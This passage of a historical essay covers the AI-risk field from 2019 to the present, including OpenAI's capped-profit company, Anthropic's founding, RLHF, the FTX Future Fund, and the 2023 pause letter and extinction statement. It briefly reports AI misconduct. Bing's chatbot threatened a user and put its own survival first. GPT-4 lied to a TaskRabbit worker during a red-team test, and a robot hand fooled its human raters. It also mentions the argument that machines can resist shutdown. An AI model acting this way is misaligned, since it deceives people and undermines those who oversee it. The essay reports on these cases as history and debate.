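In August OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* mentioned talks with more than five groups that had replicated the model. Two days later, two recent Brown University graduates released their own full-size version, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI had gained six months at most, though other developers, including Hugging Face, adopted staged release for their own models. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, more likely because GPT-2 had never been very dangerous than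 because OpenAI's caution had worked.

### A company with a cap on profits

OpenAI had concluded that the most impressive systems needed the most computing power, and that it would have to invest billions of dollars. On 11 March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that most of its staff, about 100 people, now worked for a new company, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money. The non-profit's board controlled the company, and only a minority of directors could own stakes in it. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and any returns above that would belong to the non-profit. In Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that remaining purely a non-profit would have been preferable but that data centres cost too much.

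The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan described the reactions the next day in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, which he published in 2020. Some people felt betrayed and asked what would stop the cap from rising to 1,000 times the investment. The defenders mostly thought AGI might come soon and saw the company as a necessary evil. Irpan thought the defenders were wasting their time explaining OpenAI's argument, because the critics understood it but did not believe OpenAI meant it.

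The critics were right to doubt that the arrangement would last. OpenAI abolished the cap in October 2025, when it restructured as a more conventional business. It also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*).

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) said that building a product was the obvious way to cover its costs but would change its focus. It planned instead to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI would refuse any licence that conflicted with its mission. In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to its models, including the new GPT-3, and called this its first commercial product.

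### The founding of Anthropic

Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded a competitor, Anthropic, with his sister Daniela in early 2021. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021).

The founders left over concerns about safety, but Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the *Wall Street Journal* found that power and credit also mattered. Their 2026 account draws on interviews with current and former employees of both companies. In 2017 Brockman had suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China would be close to treason, and considered quitting. He later kept Brockman off the language-model project and was angry when Brockman and Sam Altman met Barack Obama without telling him. In early 2020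 Altman accused the Amodeis of plotting against him, which they denied.

Before leaving, Amodei wrote a memo that contrasted "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which would research the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market. In June 2026 he said he had left because there was no point in arguing with people he did not trust and whose vision he did not share, according to Business Today's *Why argue with someone when you don’t have* (2026).

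Anthropic, founded in 2021, announced $124 million in funding that May, nearly 18 times what the Future of Life Institute had awarded in its first round of grants. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of that institute, led the investment, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested.

### Should careful people build dangerous machines?

Anthropic set out its reasoning in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It expected very capable AI to arrive soon, perhaps within the decade, and thought many of the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human level, which would make them hard to study on small models. Some safety methods also need a large model. In Anthropic's "Constitutional AI", for example, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, which a weak model can't do well. Large models are expensive, so a safety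 laboratory that wants to study them needs investors or customers. Anthropic conceded that its work might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and described its strategy as a balancing act.

The argument depends heavily on whether somebody else would soon build the same models anyway. If so, one more careful laboratory adds little danger, but otherwise it creates the danger it wants to study. GPT-3 is the most relevant case. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao reports that Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale up its language models as fast as possible but delay their release, so that it could use its lead to work on safety. He proposed using 10,000 advanced chips at once, when researchers considered a few dozen a lot. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. After GPT-3 came out, researchers at Google, DeepMind and Facebook pressed for large models of their own.

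Other companies were already moving toward large language models, though Hao concludes that nobody else would have made such a bet at the time. Google had invented the transformer, the design they all use, and by August 2019 Nvidia had trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2. OpenAI probably made large language models arrive sooner, but it is hard to say by how much.

Anthropic showed some restraint with its model Claude. It trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research, releasing it only after OpenAI's ChatGPT had narrowed the gap with Claude. This kept Claude off the market for about a year but did not stop OpenAI from releasing its own product. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a forum discussion of the company's essay, complained that the two supposedly safety-minded laboratories were speeding each other up. In *Big Picture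 AI Safety*, a series of 17 interviews with AI-risk researchers in 2023 and early 2024, support for the leading AGI companies was among the mistakes participants most often attributed to their own community. The sample was small and not representative, and there was no consensus.

### How a model learns from human feedback

One of the safety methods these researchers developed made language models much easier to sell. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Amodei and others at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train systems for tasks where nobody can write a formula for success. A good backflip, for instance, is hard to define in code but easy to recognise. They showed a person pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was closer to a backflip. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot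 could do a backflip.

Researchers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). With a language model it works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people rank them from best to worst.
2. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, a lead of one point 73 percent and a lead of three points 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's actual choices as closely as possible.
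3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The language model loses points for drifting too far from its original way of writing, because otherwise it may find odd text that the reward model overrates.

The result is only as good as the judgments behind it. In one early experiment, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which made people think it was grasping the ball. In 2019, a programming error at OpenAI reversed the sign of the reward while the researchers slept, and they woke to find the model answering everything with sexually explicit text.

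In early 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. GPT-3 had been trained to continue text rather than follow instructions, so when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might reply with a list of similar requests. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the system's outputs. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size as the original GPT-3, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often in tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text supplied, but it did no better on tests of bias.

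The extra training for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. By then OpenAI had made the InstructGPT models the default for its paying customers.

### Did safety research speed up commercial AI?

OpenAI used almost the same method to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Two months later Christiano, who had left OpenAI, defended his earlier research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers needed to try the simplest form of human oversight before they could study where it fails, and that other people would eventually have developed it. He also thought that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. His rough guess was that his work at OpenAI had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

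Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and estimated that ChatGPT had the effect of an extra $10 billion of investment in making AI more capable. Christiano replied that GPT-3's successors had also improved in other ways, and that the public had not noticed how good language models had become until anyone could talk to one.

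Christiano and Habryka turned out to be closer than they had seemed once they agreed on what to count as investment. Christiano thought the release of ChatGPT had shortened the time to powerful AI by one to four weeks, and Habryka thought eight to sixteen. Both figures are guesses about ChatGPT as a whole, of which RLHF was one part. Habryka worried even more that the product had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race, which would make regulation harder. Anthropic agreed with Christiano that RLHF counted as safety research, because later methods such as Constitutional AI built on it. InstructGPT suggests that RLHF was both useful to safety researchers and good for sales.

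### Forums, courses and prizes

Outside the companies, the AI-risk community created its own ways for people to enter the field. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, opened in 2018. The charity 80,000 Hours advised young people to work on AI risk and listed jobs at the AI companies. A training programme now called MATS began pairing newcomers with experienced researchers in 2021. Redwood Research and Christiano's Alignment Research Center opened as independent laboratories the same year.

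Forecasts helped AI-risk researchers decide how urgent their work was. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy compared the computing power of AI systems with that of the human brain and estimated a median date of around 2050 for AI that transforms the economy. In 2022 she moved the date to about 2040.

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published a study of this network in the journal *First Monday*. They examined its forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They found that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into a single "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge.

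The study describes recruitment and research as reinforcing each other. Its hypothetical example is a student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, discovers the forums, and takes a job building language models while following the forums' safety research in the evenings. Such people carry the community's ideas into companies, universities and government. The study does not examine other research communities in depth, so it can't show that this one is unusually closed. AI-ethics researchers also had their own conference and small circle of foundations.

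### The charge of insularity

Better evidence comes from *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into AI-risk work since January 2024. METR, a non-profit that tests the companies' models, shows how close the ties can be. It began as a project of Christiano's laboratory, and its founder and several researchers came from leading AI companies. Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, went on to lead safety work at the US government's AI testing centre and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Most people Transformer spoke to thought members of the community handled such conflicts of interest in good faith.

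To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher has to win the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, or that they were too busy. This separation has led language researchers to complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of models keep reinventing existing methods.

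The community's main defence is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the independent laboratory Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and compares three months in AI to three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science is also poor, because overworked reviewers increasingly hand the task to ChatGPT. Machine-learning researchers of every kind now post papers before review, and discussion on the forums can be quicker and more detailed than a referee's report.

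This is a good reason not to wait for a journal, but it does not explain why authors, critics and funders are so often friends. A researcher can post a paper today and still ask a sceptical stranger to check it. Outside checking matters most for claims that the whole community already expects to be true.

### The FTX Future Fund

In 2022 the community learned how much it depended on a few donors. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had decided as a student to get rich so he could give his money away, after meeting William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism. In February 2022 FTX's foundation launched the Future Fund, with MacAskill as an adviser. The fund planned to give at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion, to projects to improve humanity's long-term prospects. By September it had committed about $160 million.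 It also offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that substantially changed its estimates of the danger from AI.

In April 2022 Anthropic, then a company of about 40 people, announced $580 million in new funding from investors led by Bankman-Fried. About $500 million of it came from FTX and its sister company, three times what the Future Fund had committed to all its recipients.

FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. The $160 million was therefore the amount promised. Some recipients never got their money, and others had to consider returning what they had received. The Alignment Research Center said it would return $1.25 million. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of 80,000 Hours, agreed to return $26.8 million, all it had received from FTX that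 year.

In 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud for taking billions of dollars from FTX's customers, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The bankruptcy administrators sold the Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion to help repay the customers.

Effective altruism's reputation suffered badly. Critics argued that people who justify everything by expected value can easily justify fraud, although MacAskill and other leaders had written before the collapse that good ends do not excuse it. *Time* reported in 2023 that several leaders had heard warnings about Bankman-Fried's conduct years earlier. About three in ten effective altruists surveyed after the collapse by Rethink Priorities, a research group within the movement, said they had lost substantial trust in the movement's leaders or public figures. Open Philanthropy invited AI-risk projects that had lost their FTX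 money to apply for grants, which left the community more dependent on a single donor.

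## November 2022 to mid-2023: ChatGPT and the public warnings

On 30 November 2022, nineteen days after FTX went bankrupt, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot for the general public. On 30 May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement about the risk of human extinction from AI. Between those dates, that risk, a subject most AI researchers had avoided, reached newspaper front pages and the US Senate.

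### ChatGPT and Bing

ChatGPT had a million users within about five days of its release (Fortune, 2023). By the end of January it probably had 100 million monthly users, according to analysts at the Swiss bank UBS. TikTok took about nine months to reach that size and Instagram two and a half years, according to the Washington think tank ITIF (2023). UBS was estimating from outside the company, but even with a moderate error, ChatGPT would still have grown faster than TikTok. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) adds that daily visitors more than doubled between December and January, to about 13 million.

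OpenAI had sold access to similar models since 2020, mostly to programmers and companies. Before ChatGPT, people outside the field had to take researchers' word for how capable AI had become. Now they could ask it for a school essay and judge the result.

In February 2023 Microsoft began testing a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot ran on a newer OpenAI model, and its replies were sometimes hostile. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, published the chatbot's confidential instructions and then asked what it thought of him. It called him a threat to its security and wrote that it would probably put its own survival before his. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, it said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft soon limited conversations to five exchanges.

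Microsoft had neither intended nor foreseen Bing's threats, so newspaper readers could see a mild case of the alignment problem in a product from one of the world's largest companies. Bing had no way to act on the threats, and the model may have been continuing a familiar kind of story from the fiction in its training data. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, complained in *AI Safety Newsletter #9* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had celebrated an AI race while Bing was threatening people.

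OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. Before the release, Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center had tested whether the model could get a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. The researchers had set the task and helped with it, but GPT-4 came up with the lie itself.

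### The pause letter

Two weeks after GPT-4 came out, the press reported an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the charity behind the Puerto Rico and Asilomar conferences. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to begin at once, include every important developer and be open to outside checking. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, the letter said, governments should impose it. Other AI research and the use of existing products could continue.

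During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI also wanted governments to set up AI regulators, track large stocks of computing power, make developers liable for harm and pay for safety research. It quoted OpenAI's recent remark that independent review before training future systems might become important "at some point", and said that point had arrived.

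The letter presented the dangers as questions: whether to let machines flood people with propaganda, whether to automate away every job, including the fulfilling ones, and whether to build minds that might outnumber and replace humans, and risk losing control of civilisation. It did not mention discrimination or surveillance, although the first source it cited for AI's "profound risks" was "Stochastic Parrots", whose authors soon publicly criticised the letter. Two days after the letter became news, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) listed discrimination, bias and the concentration of economic power among the harms that concerned the institute.

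The GPT-4 limit was hard to apply. FLI suggested measuring a system's power by the total computation used to train it, but OpenAI had kept that figure secret for GPT-4, so outsiders could not tell whether a rival model exceeded it.

FLI suspected that the companies would like to pause but feared falling behind if they stopped alone, so it asked for a joint pause. It told people worried about foreign competitors that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. It also admitted that the reforms it wanted would take longer than six months, but a pause long enough to complete them would have been harder to defend to people with that worry.

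FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits. More than 1,100 people had signed when Fortune (2023) reported it on 29 March, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. FLI eventually counted over 31,000 signatures. Some early signatures were false because somebody had shared the letter on social media before FLI was ready to check names. The list briefly included China's president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, the head of AI research at Meta (formerly Facebook), who disagreed with the letter. FLI then tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list. Some real signatories said they only partly agreed with the text.

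No laboratory paused in response. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not describe this as a pause. He thought the letter lacked technical detail. In May Google announced that it was training its next large model, Gemini. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in July. According to TIME, its safety adviser was Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS.

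### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded the first AI-risk institute in 2000, did not sign the letter. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in *TIME*, Yudkowsky (2023) granted that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but he thought the letter understated the danger and was "asking for too little to solve it". He was worried about what would happen once AI became smarter than people, rather than about the "human-competitive" intelligence described in the letter. He expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built a smarter-than-human AI under anything like current conditions.

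Yudkowsky therefore wanted a worldwide ban on large training runs with no end date. He argued that governments should enforce it even by bombing data centres, and should accept some risk of nuclear war to do so. He expected the safety problem to take decades to solve, so a six-month pause would achieve almost nothing if he was right about the danger. But his remedy could itself cause a catastrophe if he was wrong. FLI's proposal suited people who considered the danger serious but were much less certain of it than he was, which probably helped it attract signatures from so many researchers.

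The next day a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether it was "crazy" to worry that everyone would die. Krueger (2023) recalls in *Facing AI extinction* that Jean-Pierre could not suppress her laughter.

### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Geoffrey Hinton was harder to ridicule because he, Bengio and LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind ChatGPT. On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that Hinton had left Google after ten years. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reports that Hinton regretted his life's work because it was hard to stop "bad actors" from misusing it.

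Hinton denied that he had left Google to criticise it. In a tweet quoted in DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how this affected Google, which he thought had "acted very responsibly". He also worried about jobs and the race between technology companies, according to Silicon Republic's *The ‘godfather of AI’ quits Google to speak of future dangers* (2023).

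Geoffrey Hinton's view of the timing had changed most. He used to think that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and he no longer did. GPT-4 seemed to him to have far more knowledge than any one person, although it had far fewer connections than a human brain, so he thought its way of learning might be better than the brain's. Thousands of copies of a model can also train on different data at the same time and pool what they learn by sharing the changes to their parameters, whereas people have to pass on knowledge slowly, in words.

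Bengio had been one of Nick Bostrom's critics in 2015, but the speed of progress up to ChatGPT convinced him that human-level AI could come much sooner than he had assumed. In May 2023 he published an essay on how "rogue" AI might arise, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8* summarises. He argued that, unlike a toaster or a calculator, an AI is often given a goal and left to choose how to reach it. The argument was close to Bostrom's, but Bengio had built much of the technology. At the end of May he told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work.

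The Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) said that warning about AI had by then become "a popular pastime", and named Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the 99-year-old Henry Kissinger among those giving warnings. It added that insiders' concerns were attracting particular attention.

### LeCun's reply

LeCun, the third winner of the award, disagreed with his colleagues. He argued that superhuman AI did not exist and that it was too early to discuss how to make it safe until somebody had a design for a machine even as clever as a dog. He thought language models lacked any grasp of the physical world and could not plan. He also argued that an intelligent machine would not try to dominate people or preserve itself, because evolution had given humans those drives and engineers need not build them into a machine.

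Later models have weakened both the case made in "Stochastic Parrots" and LeCun's argument about planning. His point about drives does not fully answer Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence, according to which a machine can resist shutdown without any wish to survive. LeCun could reply that engineers would give the machine goals and limits that prevent this, but whether they can do so reliably is the alignment problem.

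The leading experts disagreed, so a government could not settle the matter by asking one of them. Huw Price, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre on existential risk, argued in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the two sides carry different burdens of proof, because the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He used commercial aviation as a crude standard. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly one in ten million per flight. He thought the acceptable risk to the whole species should be lower still, so anyone who dismissed such a risk needed to be extremely sure.

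The obvious objection is that this reasoning would rule out almost anything if somebody imagines a large enough disaster. Price answered that the probabilities researchers gave for an AI catastrophe were "very far from tiny". But those probabilities were guesses, and LeCun rejected the assumptions behind them.

### Altman before the Senate

On 16 May a Senate subcommittee questioned Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of the AI industry. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, began by playing a speech that ChatGPT had written and another program had delivered in a copy of his voice. Senator Josh Hawley said they could not have held the hearing a year earlier, because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness", according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

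Blumenthal quoted an earlier statement by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs" and called job losses his own biggest nightmare. Altman answered the question about jobs, and Marcus then pointed out that he had not named his worst fear. Altman replied that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong it could "go quite wrong". He did not mention extinction.

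Senator John Kennedy told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, and asked each for two or three rules. Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable models, independent audits, and safety tests, including one to check whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Marcus wanted models to undergo a safety review before wide release, as new medicines do. Montgomery preferred to regulate particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency.

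Senator Richard Durbin said he could not remember large companies ever pleading with the Senate to regulate them. But Altman wanted licences for future systems, which would have largely exempted OpenAI's existing products. The senators spent much of the hearing on more immediate concerns, including election misinformation, songwriters' rights and the survival of local newspapers.

### The extinction statement

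Krueger, an AI professor, later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had initiated the statement CAIS published on 30 May. The statement is a single 22-word sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Krueger told the committee that human extinction had been a taboo topic for most of his career, and that researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it.

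Hendrycks explained to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, why the statement was so short. He wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the exact danger or the remedy, and thought that a list of 30 proposals would dilute the message. CAIS first showed the text to a few well-known researchers, including Hinton. The statement then reached the big laboratories, where employees began to sign. CAIS also confirmed each signature by email or in person, and so avoided the fake signatures that had embarrassed FLI.

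More than 350 people signed at first, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Hinton, Bengio, Russell and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), professors from Chinese universities also signed, but no leaders from Meta did. The chief executives of Google and Microsoft did not sign either, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say*, though two senior Microsoft executives did.

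Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such fears only in private. That may be true of some of them, but OpenAI and Anthropic had already said publicly that advanced AI could be very dangerous, and gave this as a reason to build it themselves. Signing also committed them to little. FLI's letter, which few people at the leading laboratories signed, had called on the companies to stop, whereas this statement called for no particular action. Critics suspected that the executives were advertising how powerful their products were. Sincere fear and commercial interest could both lead an executive to sign, so it is impossible to tell from a signature which mattered more.

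The short text concealed some disagreement. The security expert Bruce Schneier had signed it, but two days later he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he did not expect AI to cause human extinction and that he should learn not to join group statements. Andrew Ng, who had compared such worries to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, wrote in his newsletter, in a letter titled *Existential Risk?*, that he respected several of the signatories but did not understand how AI could wipe out humanity.

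### From laughter to policy papers

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in the European Parliament, and in November Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

In Washington, Altman and other AI executives met President Biden and Vice President Harris in May. Later that month, less than two months after Jean-Pierre laughed, the administration published a research plan that called for work on the "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence. The plan came out a week before the extinction statement, so the statement cannot have prompted it. The plan's call for research committed the government to much less than a law or a budget would have.

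CAIS listed the *New York Times*, CNN, Fox News, Bloomberg and the BBC among the outlets that covered its statement. The list indicates how prominent the story was, but not how much coverage of extinction increased. In June the *Columbia Journalism Review* suggested that journalists might have to get used to covering AI as an existential question, since experts were now debating it as one. It also reported the complaint that industry leaders were exaggerating the threat to seem powerful and responsible.

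CAIS cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans agreed that AI threatens humanity's future. Without an earlier poll with the same wording, the figure cannot show how much ChatGPT or the warnings had changed public opinion. Elected politicians were slower to take up the subject. Fortune (2026), looking back in September of that year, described AI at the time of Hinton's resignation as "mostly a story of astonishment", and found that claims that it could cause human extinction had long been largely absent from the Senate floor.

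## Since 2023: The dispute over extinction warnings and present harms

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) cited "Stochastic Parrots" in its pause letter of March 2023 as evidence that AI posed profound risks. Within days, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) rejected the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with a few of its proposals, such as watermarks for machine-made media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They said the letter ignored current harms: companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data, synthetic media were spreading, and power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. That January, *Time* had reported that an OpenAI contractor paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label violent and sexual text.

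They also objected to the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds", because it shifts responsibility from a company to its product. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and hold them responsible for what their systems produce. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

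The charge that the letter addressed none of these harms was too harsh, since FLI had asked about machine-made propaganda and wanted developers to be liable for harm. Both sides wanted regulation. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces much of the quarrel to one factual disagreement. AI-risk researchers generally expect that somebody will eventually be able to build autonomous systems that nobody can control, while AI-ethics researchers consider the chance of this negligible for the foreseeable future, if it is possible at all. Anyone who takes the second view will struggle to see why the subject deserves so much money, and may look for other motives.

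### The ideologies called TESCREAL

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres looked for those motives in the history of ideas. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements:

- transhumanism, which aims to improve human bodies and minds with technology
- extropianism, an optimistic branch of transhumanism
- singularitarianism, the expectation of a technological singularity
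- cosmism, which hopes that intelligent life will spread through space
- rationalism, as practised on the forum LessWrong
- effective altruism
- longtermism

DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* argues that the values behind the pursuit of AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement. Eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, later became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks discussed "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less gifted people have more children, though he expected other developments to make these pressures irrelevant. Gebru and Torres argue that the old prejudices persist among people who build AGI, and that talk of safety helps them avoid accountability.

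Brennan asks in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* whether the label tells us anything. It covers both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide ban on large training runs, and people who want to build AGI as fast as possible. Gebru and Torres think both sides believe in the same utopia, but a shared belief can't explain why the two sides want opposite laws. Bristow and colleagues point out that even critics of the TESCREAL ideologies admit that nobody knows how many AI developers hold them.

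An idea's origins also don't show whether it is true. Norbert Wiener came to fear losing control of machines by watching checkers programs. TESCREAL is more useful for explaining who paid for early AI-risk research, and why, than for judging the danger.

Gebru and Torres also argue, without relying on history, that nobody can test AGI for safety because it has no defined task. Engineers can test a speech recogniser because they know what it is for. Gebru and Torres would rather have researchers build systems with defined tasks. Andrew Critch's 2016 submission to the White House suggests that some AI-risk researchers would agree with much of this.

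### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

The most common criticism of extinction warnings is the distraction argument:

1. Attention, money and officials' time for AI's dangers are limited.
2. Warnings about extinction use up some of them that would otherwise go to present harms.
3. Present harms are documented, while extinction is speculation.
4. Therefore the warnings leave people whom AI already harms with less protection than they should have.

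The journal *Nature* took this side in a June 2023 editorial, telling readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price replied with his argument about burdens of proof, which attacked the third premise. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee sided with *Nature*. The committee found the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers, though it could not rule out a catastrophe.

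Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, dispute the second premise. They break the supposed distraction into steps and ask whether each one happened, whether the warnings caused it, and whether it took anything away from work on present harms. Critics say that the warnings attract investment. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT explains both the money and the alarm. Critics also say that politicians now legislate for future risks, but California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though there may be some trade-offs. Risto Uuk, one of the seven co-authors, works for FLI.

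They show that present harms stayed on the agenda, but not how much attention these would have received without the warnings. The answer probably depends on the resource. Much of the money for AI risk came from effective altruists, who would more likely have spent it on malaria or pandemics than on algorithmic fairness. But summits have limited time and regulators have limited staff, so work on extinction risk can leave less of both for present harms.

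Public concern is easier to study. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants, all American except for 1,500 people in Britain in the second experiment. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

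The extinction headlines worked. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of present harms should have fallen. Compared with the control group, those ratings changed as follows:

| Rating of present harms | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000) | June (4,800) |
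|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the first figure, an increase, remained clearly significant after a statistical correction for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. The drop of 0.42, the only result that fits the distraction argument, narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance and did not recur in the larger June study. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

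*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, took the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments don't prove that much. Participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, and a person can rate two dangers highly without taking anything from either, whereas an editor has limited space on the front page and must choose between stories. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is right that the experiments count against distraction in individual minds but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

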